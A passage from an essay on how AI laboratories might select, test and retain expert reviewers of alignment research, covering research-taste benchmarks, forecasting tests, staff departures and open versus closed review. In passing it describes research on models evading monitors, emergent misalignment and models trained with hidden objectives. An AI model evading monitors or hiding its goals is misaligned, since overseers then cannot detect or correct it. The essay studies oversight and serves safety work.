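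A panel can also appoint a critic. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategy case, and the groups with an assigned devil's advocate made better recommendations than those that sought consensus, though the consensus groups enjoyed the work more. Someone who really disagrees may be more useful, since Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that groups thought of more and better solutions with a sincere dissenter than with a person playing devil's advocate. Assigning a critic is easier, though, because sincere dissent requires a panel member who sees the problem differently.

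Managers may find a diverse panel harder to trust. In another study that Fuqua School of Business describes, participants relied on four consultants to predict a company's value. Participants who saw only the consultants' fields of expertise preferred a diverse group, but those who saw only the predictions preferred consultants who agreed with each other. Diverse groups agreed less often, so a laboratory could deliberately recruit a diverse panel and then ignore its advice because the members disagreed.

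### How mixed the alignment field is

Alignment researchers disagree a lot about the risk itself. In a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger, 44 people working on long-term risks from AI estimated the chance that the future will be drastically worse than it could have been because AI systems don't do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 30%, but answers varied enormously. Most of the roughly 117 people he contacted didn't reply, and the survey predates research agents, so it is poor evidence of what people think now. But it suggests that a laboratory could find experts in the field with different theories of the risk.

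Alignment researchers collaborate little with researchers in the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased decisions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences and found that 83% of collaborations stayed within one community, and that 5% of the papers provided more than 85% of the connections between the two. The separation is only partial, since about half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both fields. The study also leaves out preprints, the form in which much alignment research appears.

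In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) included preprints from safety laboratories. They used an AI model to classify about 3,500 papers on AI safety and AI ethics, and 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field. Much of this separation may be harmless, since a paper on detecting deception in a language model has little reason to discuss biased lending decisions. But the two fields share some concerns, including transparency and reproducibility, so ethics researchers could plausibly help review alignment work. Neither study tested whether they would find errors that alignment researchers miss.

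Many potential reviewers also work in the same few organisations and cities. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have prominent alignment teams, and many of the independent groups are in the San Francisco Bay Area or London. People move between these organisations, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI for Anthropic. If a panel had one member from each company, its members would have different financial interests but might have learned the same methods from the same colleagues.

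### The need for shared concepts

Reviewers recruited from far outside the field may not understand the work well enough to judge it. To decide what an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about the next system, a reviewer needs to know how such models are made, what scheming means, and how earlier tests of this kind went wrong. An outsider without that knowledge will raise many false alarms. The AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study had this problem when they criticised papers for following normal practice in the papers' own field.

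Teaching outsiders the concepts would reduce the false alarms but could also pass on the field's blind spots. If every course on scheming starts from the same theory, a physicist who takes one may make the same assumption as everyone else. The right amount of training probably depends on the task. An outsider needs little training to notice that an agent reported only one of the 40 analyses it ran, but a lot to estimate the chance that the next model is scheming.

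*Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019) suggests a way to keep both shared concepts and different views. In its simulations, mixing people of different abilities within each neighbourhood of a network helped, and the network did best in the long run when people with the same knowledge stayed together, because this preserved the differences between neighbourhoods. A laboratory could apply this by forming two or three small teams that each share a set of concepts and can follow an argument to the end, instead of putting one outsider on every panel. The teams would reach separate verdicts on the same evidence before comparing them. This would take more people than a single panel, and the laboratory would still need someone to settle disagreements between the teams.

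## Whether good judges of alignment research can be identified

Anyone who settles disagreements between expert teams needs judgement that both teams have reason to trust. A small group depends more on each member's judgement than a large one does, because each member settles a larger share of the disagreements. Members need evaluative judgement, which researchers often call research taste. It is the ability to tell sound and important research from research that is unsound or unimportant. Advocates of a small group believe that few people have much of it, but a laboratory can only benefit from choosing a small group on this basis if it can identify those people.

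### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how often experienced alignment researchers prefer the same research proposals. They collected 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to Anthropic's fellowship programme, and used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have motivated them. The model then wrote new proposals to answer those questions and some that the team added. The final set has three proposals for each of 45 questions. One proposal would test whether a model gets better at evading its monitors after reading transcripts of its own earlier monitored work.

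The ten raters had between six months and four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (worthy of a full-time alignment researcher) and reported their confidence. They then formed two pairs, and each pair discussed its disagreements and revised its scores. To measure agreement, Baig and colleagues compared each rater's preferences between proposals with those of the other pair (the held-out raters), who had not heard that rater's discussion.

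| Rater's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Chance would give 50%. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, and only the strongly confident ratings made after discussion clearly beat chance, as one of the researchers confirmed in the replies to *TASTE*. The 68% comes from only about 60 comparisons.

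Agreement is also low outside alignment research. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), three graduate students with reviewing experience compared AI-written proposals with ones derived from published papers. All three agreed on only 5–12% of the pairs. If each had chosen at random between the two proposals and a tie, all three would have agreed 11% of the time.

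To build a benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a strongly confident rater had scored at least two points apart after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. Held-out raters agreed with an estimated 77% of these labels, or about 70% when the four most frequent proposals are excluded. Three raters supplied 79 of the 92 labels, and one of them supplied 38, so the benchmark mostly records their taste. The filtering also discards difficult cases, which a small group of expert overseers couldn't do.

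The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and most of the other models were close to 50%. Models tended to favour the proposal that best answered the question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels when the two proposals answered different questions, but only 31% when they answered the same one. One commenter objected that the raters had a discussion and the models didn't. Another estimated that the raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, which seemed too little for a considered opinion.

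More time would probably have prevented some of the disagreements. Baig and colleagues used an AI model to classify 129 disagreements, and about a third came from misreading, confusing text or ignorance of earlier work. Closer reading is unlikely to settle the 23% that came from different expectations about how techniques generalise or how future AI systems will behave, or the 21% that came from giving different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty.

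### Agreement is not correctness

If one of two proposals really is better, two raters who disagree can't both be right. When they disagree on a share $D$ of pairs, their average accuracy therefore has an upper limit:

$$\text{average accuracy} \le 1 - \frac{D}{2}$$

Two raters who agree 53% of the time can be right at most 76.5% of the time on average, and two who agree 68% of the time at most 84%. But agreement does little to guarantee accuracy, because raters can agree and both be wrong. If their errors were independent, 68% agreement would imply that each rater was right 80% of the time. However, people who trained in the same programmes and read the same papers may agree because they share the same fashionable views.

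Agreement with other raters also can't identify the best judges. Before discussion, the ten raters' individual agreement rates ranged from 45% to 61%, no wider a range than we'd expect by chance if they were all equally good at matching the others. A researcher who correctly rejected an idea the others liked would also have scored badly on this measure.

Other benchmarks of research taste have similar problems. *IdeaTaste* (2026) measures how well AI models anticipate the problems and methods that researchers later pursue, and it warns that a close match doesn't imply higher quality. *TastyBench* uses how quickly papers gather citations as its standard. A judge chosen by either standard might be good at predicting what becomes popular rather than at judging quality.

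### Predicting which idea will work

Experiments give a better standard because their results show who was right. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model. They counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They then recruited 25 language model researchers, five for each of five topics including alignment, to predict which idea was better. These experts had written 18.6 papers on average and spent about nine minutes on each prediction.

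Majority votes in groups of five experts picked the better idea in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%), which is no better than guessing. However, Wen and colleagues had chosen difficult pairs, and with only 45 of them, the majority's true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 34% to 64%. Individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would agree with their own majority 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps decide it.

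Wen and colleagues also picked the most accurate expert on each topic, and these five people were right 60% of the time. This is poor evidence that they were better judges, because they were chosen and scored on the same questions. If five people guess at random on nine questions each, the best of them will get about 69% right on average. The experts' guesses overlapped somewhat, which would lower that figure, but luck could easily explain the 60%.

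A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and able to search for papers was right on 64.4% of the 45 pairs and 77% of a larger set of 1,585. Models without this training did no better than chance.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested how well expert ratings of research ideas hold up after the ideas have been tried. They gave 43 researchers one idea each for a new way of prompting language models. Experts had proposed 19 of the ideas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had generated 24. Each researcher spent about 100 hours running experiments and writing a short paper. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the results.

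| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

A panel choosing from the proposals would have favoured the AI ideas, which turned out no better than the human ones and possibly worse (the final differences aren't statistically significant when each idea counts once). The correlation between an idea's ratings before and after testing was weak in most cases, and moderately negative for excitement about the AI ideas. Some of this may be noise, because different reviewers often disagree about the same paper. But Si and colleagues found that the early reviewers often assumed a method would work, while later reviewers could see that it didn't, or that the experiments omitted an obvious comparison. So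 where agents can test ideas easily, a small group of experts may do better to spend less time ranking proposals and more time judging results.

Alignment researchers have also failed to predict an important result in their own field. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code without warning the user, and it began giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told 80,000 Hours that before revealing the result, they had asked people to predict it in a small survey, and the respondents hadn't expected it.

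This is weak evidence about judgement in general, because the team already knew the result was surprising when it ran the survey. The correct answer may also be more complicated than it first seemed. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment but reports that it depended heavily on minor features of the training data. A few good examples seemed to remove the misalignment almost at once, but response length largely explained the effect.

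### When to trust an expert's intuition

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman studied errors of judgement, while Klein studied professionals, such as firefighters, who make good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that intuition deserves trust when the environment is regular enough for the available clues to predict outcomes and the expert has had a long time to learn those clues from quick, clear feedback. Chess players meet both conditions, but people who forecast politics years ahead don't, because the clues are too unreliable.

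Some alignment research is probably regular enough for people to learn to judge it. The success of Wen and colleagues' trained model suggests that descriptions of ideas contain clues about which will work, although the researchers can't rule out that the model relied on irrelevant features. But AI systems change every few months, and clues that worked for one model may fail for the next. The final safety judgement also depends on how reliably the behaviour of today's systems predicts that of much more capable ones, which nobody knows.

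Feedback is easier to improve. An experiment on a small model can return a score within hours, and agents now run far more of these experiments than any researcher could use for practice. Practice questions can also come from public leaderboards, which *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) uses to build a large collection of idea pairs with known winners. Training on these pairs made a language model better at predicting the winner, and a person who practised on thousands of them might improve too.

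On fuzzy tasks, the feedback on an expert's judgement is usually another expert's opinion. Experts may never learn whether a final safety judgement was right, because a scheming system that is behaving well looks the same as an aligned one. Even clear scores can mislead, since a researcher who learns to predict benchmark results may learn little about how models behave in deployment.

Feedback can also reward bad judgement. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor known for recognising typhoid before symptoms appeared. He examined patients' tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease. Similarly, a senior researcher's favourite direction could receive more staff and computing power, produce more papers as a result, and so appear to confirm the original choice.

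Kahneman and Klein also warned that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. The TASTE results don't contradict this, since they show only that confident raters agreed with others more often after discussion. Professionals can also be skilled at some parts of their job and poor at others. Someone who is excellent at finding faults in experiments may be no better than others at estimating the chance that the next model is scheming, so a laboratory would have to test these abilities separately.

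### Reputation and questions with known answers

Researchers' reputations among their colleagues may not show who the good judges are. In *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman and colleagues asked experts to predict how well they and their colleagues would do on sets of questions. The experts' rankings of one another were consistent but were a poor guide to who did well. Reputation may be more reliable for skills that colleagues can observe, such as finding errors in proofs, than for forecasts that nobody records or scores.

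Roger Cooke, a mathematician who studies expert judgement, developed a method that judges experts by a test instead of by reputation. Experts answer questions from their own field whose true answers the organiser knows or will soon know. For each number they are asked to estimate, they give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. The true answer should fall between the low and high values 90% of the time.

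The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. An expert could do well by giving enormous ranges, so the method also measures how informative the ranges are:

$$\text{weight} \propto \text{calibration} \times \text{informativeness}$$

Experts whose calibration falls below a chosen cut-off get no weight. Calibration falls very quickly as experts become overconfident. These are the approximate scores for 20 questions when the misses fall about evenly on both sides:

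| True answers inside the 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 0.83 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

The third expert would have almost no influence over the group's estimate, even with an informativeness score three times as high as the others'. In alignment research, the test questions could be about what score a model will get on a disguised honesty test, or how much a training method will reduce sycophancy in a larger model. The method assumes that people who answer these questions well will also do well on the question that matters. That assumption is reasonable for a question about next month's experiment, but much more doubtful for one about a system unlike any that exists.

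### How organisations choose judges now

AI companies mostly use their own employees as judges. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, most of the company's automated tests of AI research ability were too easy for the model. The system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, therefore relied partly on a survey of 16 staff. None of them thought the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, even given better tools.

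The respondents had used the model in their own work, which outsiders could not have done as easily. But the survey gave every opinion the same weight, regardless of the person's forecasting record, and all the respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model. The survey also had only 16 respondents. If one in ten of the company's researchers had thought the model could do it, 16 picked at random would still have had an 18% chance of all saying no. Anthropic's later estimates of how much of its research Claude leads use work records, so they depend less on what a few people remember or believe, though someone still has to decide how to rate the records.

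Fellowships have started to test for research taste directly. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes the summer 2026 selection for a programme that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors. Roughly 2,200 people applied, and the analysis tests whether a work test of research taste predicted who was ranked and added information beyond a composite score. This is a sensible check on a selection process, but a ranking is still an opinion about the applicants. Establishing who had good taste would require looking at their later work or predictions.

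Selection meetings can't easily provide that evidence either. In December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered the best two of 40 AI-written proposals in the first round of selection for Anthropic's fellowship. One came last and the other 37th out of 74, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. The selectors may have been right about both, but the ranking alone can't confirm that.

### A test that a laboratory could run

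A laboratory could test candidates with a combination of predictions, planted errors and repeated items. For the predictions, it would randomly pick planned experiments and ask candidates for the probability that one method will beat another on a test the agents haven't seen. The results must be unpublished so that candidates and their AI tools can't look them up. The laboratory should choose the experiments before anyone knows the results, or it will tend to pick surprising ones. It should also repeat each experiment with different training data before treating the result as correct, because emergent misalignment turned out to be very sensitive to such details.

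The Brier score is a simple way to mark a prediction. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if the method won, 0 if it lost), so lower scores are better. Someone who gives an 80% chance scores 0.04 if the method wins and 0.64 if it loses, while someone who says 50% scores 0.25 either way, so people who know when they are unsure get better scores.

The test can screen out people with no skill at prediction, but it can't rank the good judges because that would take too many questions. If a candidate can pick the better method 65% of the time, the laboratory needs about 85 questions to distinguish them reliably from someone who is guessing, which takes about 13 hours at nine minutes per question. To distinguish the same candidate from one who is right 60% of the time, it would need nearly 1,500 questions for each candidate, or more than 200 hours each.

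Luck also matters more as the number of candidates grows. If 50 people all guessed on 85 questions, the best of them would probably get about 62% right. The laboratory should therefore give the top scorers a second set of questions and ignore their first scores when deciding whom to keep.

Planting errors in finished work would test whether candidates can find faults in it. Reviewers for medical journals found between a quarter and a third of planted errors. This part of the test also needs some sound projects and some real errors that earlier reviewers missed, as a test of AI tools does.

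For the repeated items, candidates would see some projects again several weeks later, with different names and layout. The upper limit on the accuracy of two raters also applies to one person judging twice, so a candidate who reverses 20% of their choices between proposals can't be right more than 90% of the time on average across the two rounds. The laboratory could also swap the order of two proposals. In TASTE, this shifted some models' stated probabilities by as much as 25 percentage points. A consistent candidate may still be wrong, so this part of the test can only count against people.

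Testing fifty candidates for 20 hours each would use 1,000 hours of expert time, in a field with only a few hundred people. The laboratory would have to repeat the test as models change. The test's most serious limit is that questions with known answers are mostly well-defined, while a small group of experts matters most for fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks.

Models trained to be misaligned could partly fill this gap. In 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it without telling them the objective. Three found it. A laboratory could give candidates evidence about a mix of such models and ordinary ones, and ask for the probability that each model has a hidden objective. This would be the practice most similar to the final safety judgement, but people design these objectives, and a more capable system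 might hide its own much better.

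## What happens when key people leave

A laboratory that has found good judges still faces key-person risk, the risk that an organisation loses an essential ability when one or a few people leave.

An expert who resigns usually gives notice and can explain the work to a successor, but one who falls ill may not get the chance. A rival may recruit several members of a team at once. Their knowledge stays in the field, but they may not be free to discuss their old employer's models. Managers can also dismiss an expert after a disagreement, which is especially damaging in a group of reviewers because it removes someone who was willing to object.

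Pressure on experts can do similar harm even if nobody leaves. If a release needs the approval of two experts, managers who want to go ahead only have to win over two people. An expert who gives in is still on staff, so the laboratory may not realise that it has lost the independent judgement it relied on.

### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months after the company set up the Superalignment team they led. According to Fortune (2024), the company then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other work. Leopold Aschenbrenner had already gone, reportedly fired over a leak, according to an earlier Fortune report.

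Having deputies for the two leaders might not have saved the team. Inc. Arabia's *OpenAI Dissolves Superalignment Team* reports that Leike blamed longstanding disagreements about the company's priorities and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that OpenAI never fulfilled its pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to the team's problem.

The departures and the end of the team are well documented, but we can only infer how much research was lost. According to Quartz, OpenAI said that other research groups would absorb the team's work, but this doesn't show which projects continued. At least one line of research continued elsewhere. Anthropic's April 2026 study used a problem the team had introduced, weak-to-strong supervision. Leike himself moved to Anthropic, so the field kept his judgement.

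Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, announced his departure in July 2026. His predecessor, Lilian Weng, had left to co-found a rival, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* reports that Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at OpenAI, would temporarily replace Heidecke. The safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who would take a new post covering both research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the new structure would give safety work an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches.

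Stan (2026), in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*, describes the change as the latest in a long line of safety exits and disbanded teams. More people left within weeks, including Chloé Bakalar, reportedly OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, and reportedly Josh Achiam, former leader of the Mission Alignment team, which the company disbanded earlier in 2026. But Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* warns against assuming that they left for the same reason. Press reports about one company also can't show how often safety experts leave elsewhere, or whether the remaining staff missed more errors afterwards.

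### Two experts in each speciality

An illustrative example shows how quickly a small group can lose an ability. Suppose a laboratory has four specialities with two experts in each, and each expert has a 20% chance of leaving within a year. If they leave independently, the chance that a particular speciality loses both is $0.2 \times 0.2$, or 4%. The chance that at least one of the four specialities loses both is

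$$1 - (1 - 0.2^2)^4 \approx 0.15$$

or 15%. With three experts in each speciality, the chance that at least one loses all three is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2^3)^4 \approx 0.03$$

or 3%. Both figures assume that the laboratory replaces nobody during the year. If a fully trained successor could start one month after each departure, two experts per speciality would also bring the risk down to about 3%. However, few people could take over difficult alignment reviews so quickly.

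The calculation also assumes that departures are independent, but a single dispute, layoff or rival's offer could cause several. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year of a serious dispute, and each expert has an 80% chance of leaving if it happens. If each expert has about a 13% chance of leaving in a year without one, each expert's overall chance of leaving in a given year is still 20%.

| Experts in each speciality | Some speciality loses everyone, independent departures | Some speciality loses everyone, linked departures |
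|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15% | 16% |
| 3 | 3% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.6% | 9% |

With two experts in each speciality, the risk hardly changes, because the losses are concentrated in the years with a dispute. But adding a third expert now helps much less, and adding a fourth makes almost no difference. The chance of losing all eight people in one year, with two in each speciality, also rises from about one in 400,000 to one in 60.

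### How software projects survive the loss of their developers

Open-source software provides some of the best data on organisations that rely on very few people. A project's truck factor is the smallest number of developers whose departure would put it in serious trouble (the name comes from imagining that a truck hits them). *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors* (Avelino, Passos and colleagues, 2016) estimated this number for 133 popular projects. It used each project's history to work out who knew each file well enough to maintain it. It then removed the developer who knew the most files, and repeated this until the remaining developers covered less than half of the files.

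In 65% of the projects, the truck factor was one or two, whereas Linux's was 57. The measure is fairly crude. Homebrew, a program that installs other software, had a truck factor of 250 when the count included thousands of short installation recipes, and only two without them. When Avelino and colleagues asked developers whether losing these key people would put their project in trouble, those from 30 projects agreed at least partly and those from 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought someone else would take over.

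Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019), in *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, studied how often projects survive losing all their key developers. Of 1,932 popular projects, 315 (16%) had lost all of them, meaning none had contributed for at least a year. New key developers rescued 128 of these (41%), and usually one person was enough. Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024), in *Myth*, repeated the analysis on 36,464 projects, including many less popular ones. About 90% had lost all their key developers at least once, and only 27% of those found a new one.

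In about half of the rescues in the 2019 study, all the new key developers had contributed to the project before. Some rescuers had trouble getting permission to change the code because the old maintainers were no longer around to grant it. More than a third of the rescues took over a year, which would be too slow for a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

These developers were mostly volunteers, whereas a laboratory can pay someone to take over. But a stalled software project is easy to notice because the updates stop. A laboratory that loses its only expert on hidden objectives might keep approving results in that area without anyone realizing what the remaining reviewers are missing.

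### When a leading scientist dies

Losing a leading expert sometimes helps a field. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active, and compared their subfields with similar ones whose leading scientists had survived. After a death, the number of papers by the scientist's collaborators fell by 20.7%, but the number by outsiders who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6%. The number of outsiders' papers that reached the top 1% for citations rose more, by about 38%.

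The outsiders worked on mainstream questions in the subfield but drew on different earlier research. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that the eminent scientists had used their influence over grants or journals to keep outsiders away. The prospect of challenging a leading figure seems to have been enough to discourage them. Fewer outsiders entered subfields where the dead scientist's collaborators could limit access to funding or journals.

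A dominant expert in a small review group might likewise discourage colleagues from questioning a shared assumption, and the group might find its blind spots more easily after that person leaves. But the benefit would probably come too late. In the life sciences, the outsiders' extra papers took about five years to make up for the drop in the collaborators' output. Outsiders also can't review a laboratory's private results unless it invites them. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure, and the number of papers published is a poor measure of how many errors reviewers catch.

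### Writing down a proof before its experts retire

Mathematicians have spent decades trying to keep one proof usable after its experts die. The theorem it proves lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of the mathematics of symmetry, much as prime numbers are the building blocks of whole numbers. The proof takes up 10,000 to 15,000 pages in hundreds of articles by more than 100 authors. In 2015, Scientific American reported that four mathematicians, aged 66 to 71, might be the only living people who understood it. One of them, Stephen Smith, said that they could die, retire or forget.

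Daniel Gorenstein, who had led much of the original effort, recruited Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon by 1982 to help him write the whole proof in one series of books. Solomon recalls in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that some of the original articles relied on others that nobody ever published. Gorenstein died in 1992, but his colleagues continued. They recruited younger mathematicians, which was difficult because many of that generation thought of the theorem as finished. In 2018 Solomon hoped to complete the twelve volumes by 2023. In November 2024, *The state of finite simple groups* (Wu, 2024) described the last volumes as near completion.

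The project survived its founder's death because two other people already knew the plan. But it has taken more than 40 years, even though its subject has exact definitions and clear standards of proof. An alignment expert's sense that something is wrong with an experiment may be much harder to write down.

Written work can still be useful decades later. OpenAI's long proof about particle physics builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten as believing that people would have finished the job by the 1990s if there had been ten Balabans. The written methods survived, but if Witten is right, too few people could carry them further. The committee assessing the new proof accepted it on 10 November, but its members say they don't claim to fully understand it.

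### Preparing for departures

A deputy is the most direct protection against losing an expert, but only if the deputy has practised making the expert's decisions. A laboratory could have the expert and the deputy write separate verdicts on the same results and then discuss the differences. It could also ask an expert to stop reviewing for two weeks and see which decisions stall and which verdicts change. Deputies who learn from only one expert may pick up that person's blind spots, so it would help if each deputy worked with more than one.

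Avelino and colleagues asked developers what would reduce the impact of losing key people. Documentation was the most common answer, with 36 mentions, compared with 15 for an active community. A developer of Homebrew-cask, which had already lost its main author, said the project was coping because it had thorough documentation and people ready to teach newcomers its rules. The survey collected developers' opinions and did not measure how much documentation helps. A useful record of reviewers' decisions would include the reasons for each one and the evidence that would have changed it. It would need to cover rejected results too, or a successor might accept a method that the previous expert had already found unsound.

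Rotating experts between specialities can protect each speciality without new hires. Suppose each pair of experts in the example also learned one other pair's speciality, so that four people could cover each one. If departures are independent, the chance of losing any speciality would fall from 15% to about 0.6%, compared with 3% if the laboratory instead hired a third expert for each. This assumes that people become good enough at their second speciality to judge difficult cases. They would also have less time for reviews while learning it. Moving a senior expert to another topic for a while might also encourage colleagues to question that expert's assumptions, without the laboratory having to wait for the expert to resign.

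Organisations could also share reviewers. If one of the three reviewers in each speciality worked for another organisation, a dispute inside the laboratory would be less likely to remove all three. In the example with linked departures, the yearly risk would fall from 10% to about 5.5% if the outsiders leave independently. The laboratory would have to give the outsiders enough access to do the work, which rival companies may be reluctant to do. If several companies relied on the same reviewer, that person's illness would affect all of them, so they would need a pool of reviewers.

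A laboratory could appoint reviewers for fixed terms, require the board's consent to remove one early, and keep a record of every objection that managers overrule. Experts have less reason to give in when managers can't easily dismiss them, and less reason to resign when they expect a fair hearing. These measures wouldn't resolve a disagreement like the one Leike described, and there is little direct evidence of how well they would work in an AI company.

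Requiring several approvals helps only if the reviewers can resist pressure independently. Suppose a release needs three approvals, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of giving in to pressure to approve an unsafe system. If they decide independently, the chance that all three give in is $0.3^3$, or 2.7%. If they all depend on the same manager and react in the same way, the chance is still 30%. OpenAI's decision to put research and safety under one executive could create this problem, unless reviewers can take their objections to someone else, such as the board.

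## Closed expert review and open scrutiny

Reviewers inside a laboratory can take an objection to the board only if they notice a problem, and they may miss the same problems as their colleagues, so the laboratory can also ask outsiders to look. In closed review, a few chosen outsiders get access to the agents' transcripts, the code and the unreleased models. In open scrutiny, the laboratory publishes its results and anyone can look for mistakes, but only in what it has published.

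Closed reviewers can find problems that leave no trace in a paper, such as 39 analyses that an agent ran but didn't report. Open scrutiny can reach people with useful skills whom the laboratory would not have thought to invite.

Which works better depends on how much the paper reveals and how many people read it. In the earlier model of shared blind spots, three similar reviewers missed 30% of serious flaws. Suppose 40% of those missed flaws are visible in the published paper and the rest only in internal records. If ten outsiders read the paper closely, and each independently finds 20% of the visible flaws, the share that gets past everyone is

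$$0.3 \times (0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8^{10}) \approx 0.19$$

With only one outside reader, 28% of flaws remain undetected. No number of outside readers could bring this below 18%, but a single outsider with full access who found half of the missed flaws would bring it down to 15%. If 80% of the missed flaws were visible in the paper, however, ten outside readers would do better than that outsider, leaving about 9%.

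### Twelve referees and the Kepler conjecture

In 1611, Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998. It combined about 250 pages of argument with three gigabytes of computer programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to a panel of 12 referees. In 2003 the head of the panel, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that the panel was 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all of the computer calculations. The journal's editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy.

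The journal published the proof in 2005. By then Hales had started a project to write a formal version for a proof assistant, and he and 21 colleagues finished it in 2014.

The referees had years and could examine everything, but they could not check that much calculation by hand. Extra referees would probably have had the same problem. Computer checking solved it because the conjecture has an exact statement. A panel that was 99% certain a new AI system wasn't scheming could not settle its remaining doubt with a formal proof.

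### Heartbleed and the code that few people read

OpenSSL is free software that a large share of websites use to encrypt their traffic. At the end of 2011, its developers added a feature that lets one computer check that another is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and states its length, and the second sends the message back. But the new code didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send a few letters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive up to 64 kilobytes of the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys.

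The error that became known as Heartbleed entered OpenSSL after one member of the team reviewed the change and missed it. Anyone could read the code, but the faulty version was in use for two years before the error became public in April 2014. OpenSSL had one full-time developer at the time and received about $2,000 a year in donations.

An engineer at Google and a team at Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, eventually found the error independently. Open code made their discovery easier, but their employers also paid them to look. Large companies later pledged millions of dollars to support software of this kind. If laboratories published everything their agents produced, the few hundred researchers in the alignment field would leave most of it unread.

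### The disputed proof of the abc conjecture

Even people who do look may not agree. The abc conjecture is, roughly, that if whole numbers satisfy $a + b = c$, and $a$ and $b$ are divisible by high powers of prime numbers, then $c$ usually isn't. In 2012 Shinichi Mochizuki of Kyoto University posted four papers on his website, more than 500 pages in all, in which he claimed to prove the conjecture with a theory he had developed largely alone. Hardly anyone could follow the papers, even though they were public.

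Some mathematicians who spent a long time studying the theory accepted the proof, and many of them had close ties to Mochizuki. In March 2018, Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix visited him in Kyoto for five days to discuss it. They concluded that one essential step had a gap that small changes could not repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. In 2021 his institute's journal published the papers. He is the journal's chief editor, but a committee that excluded him handled the papers.

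Most number theorists outside that circle remain unconvinced. Kirti Joshi of the University of Arizona has proposed another route to a proof, which both Mochizuki and Scholze reject. In 2025 Mochizuki endorsed translating the theory into the proof assistant Lean, but nobody had finished by the end of that year.

An alignment team could end up in a similar position with its own theory. The people who understood the theory best would be those who helped develop it, and they might dismiss outsiders' objections as misunderstandings. Sometimes they would be right, so the laboratory couldn't settle the matter by counting how many outsiders disagreed.

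### Six days at OpenAI

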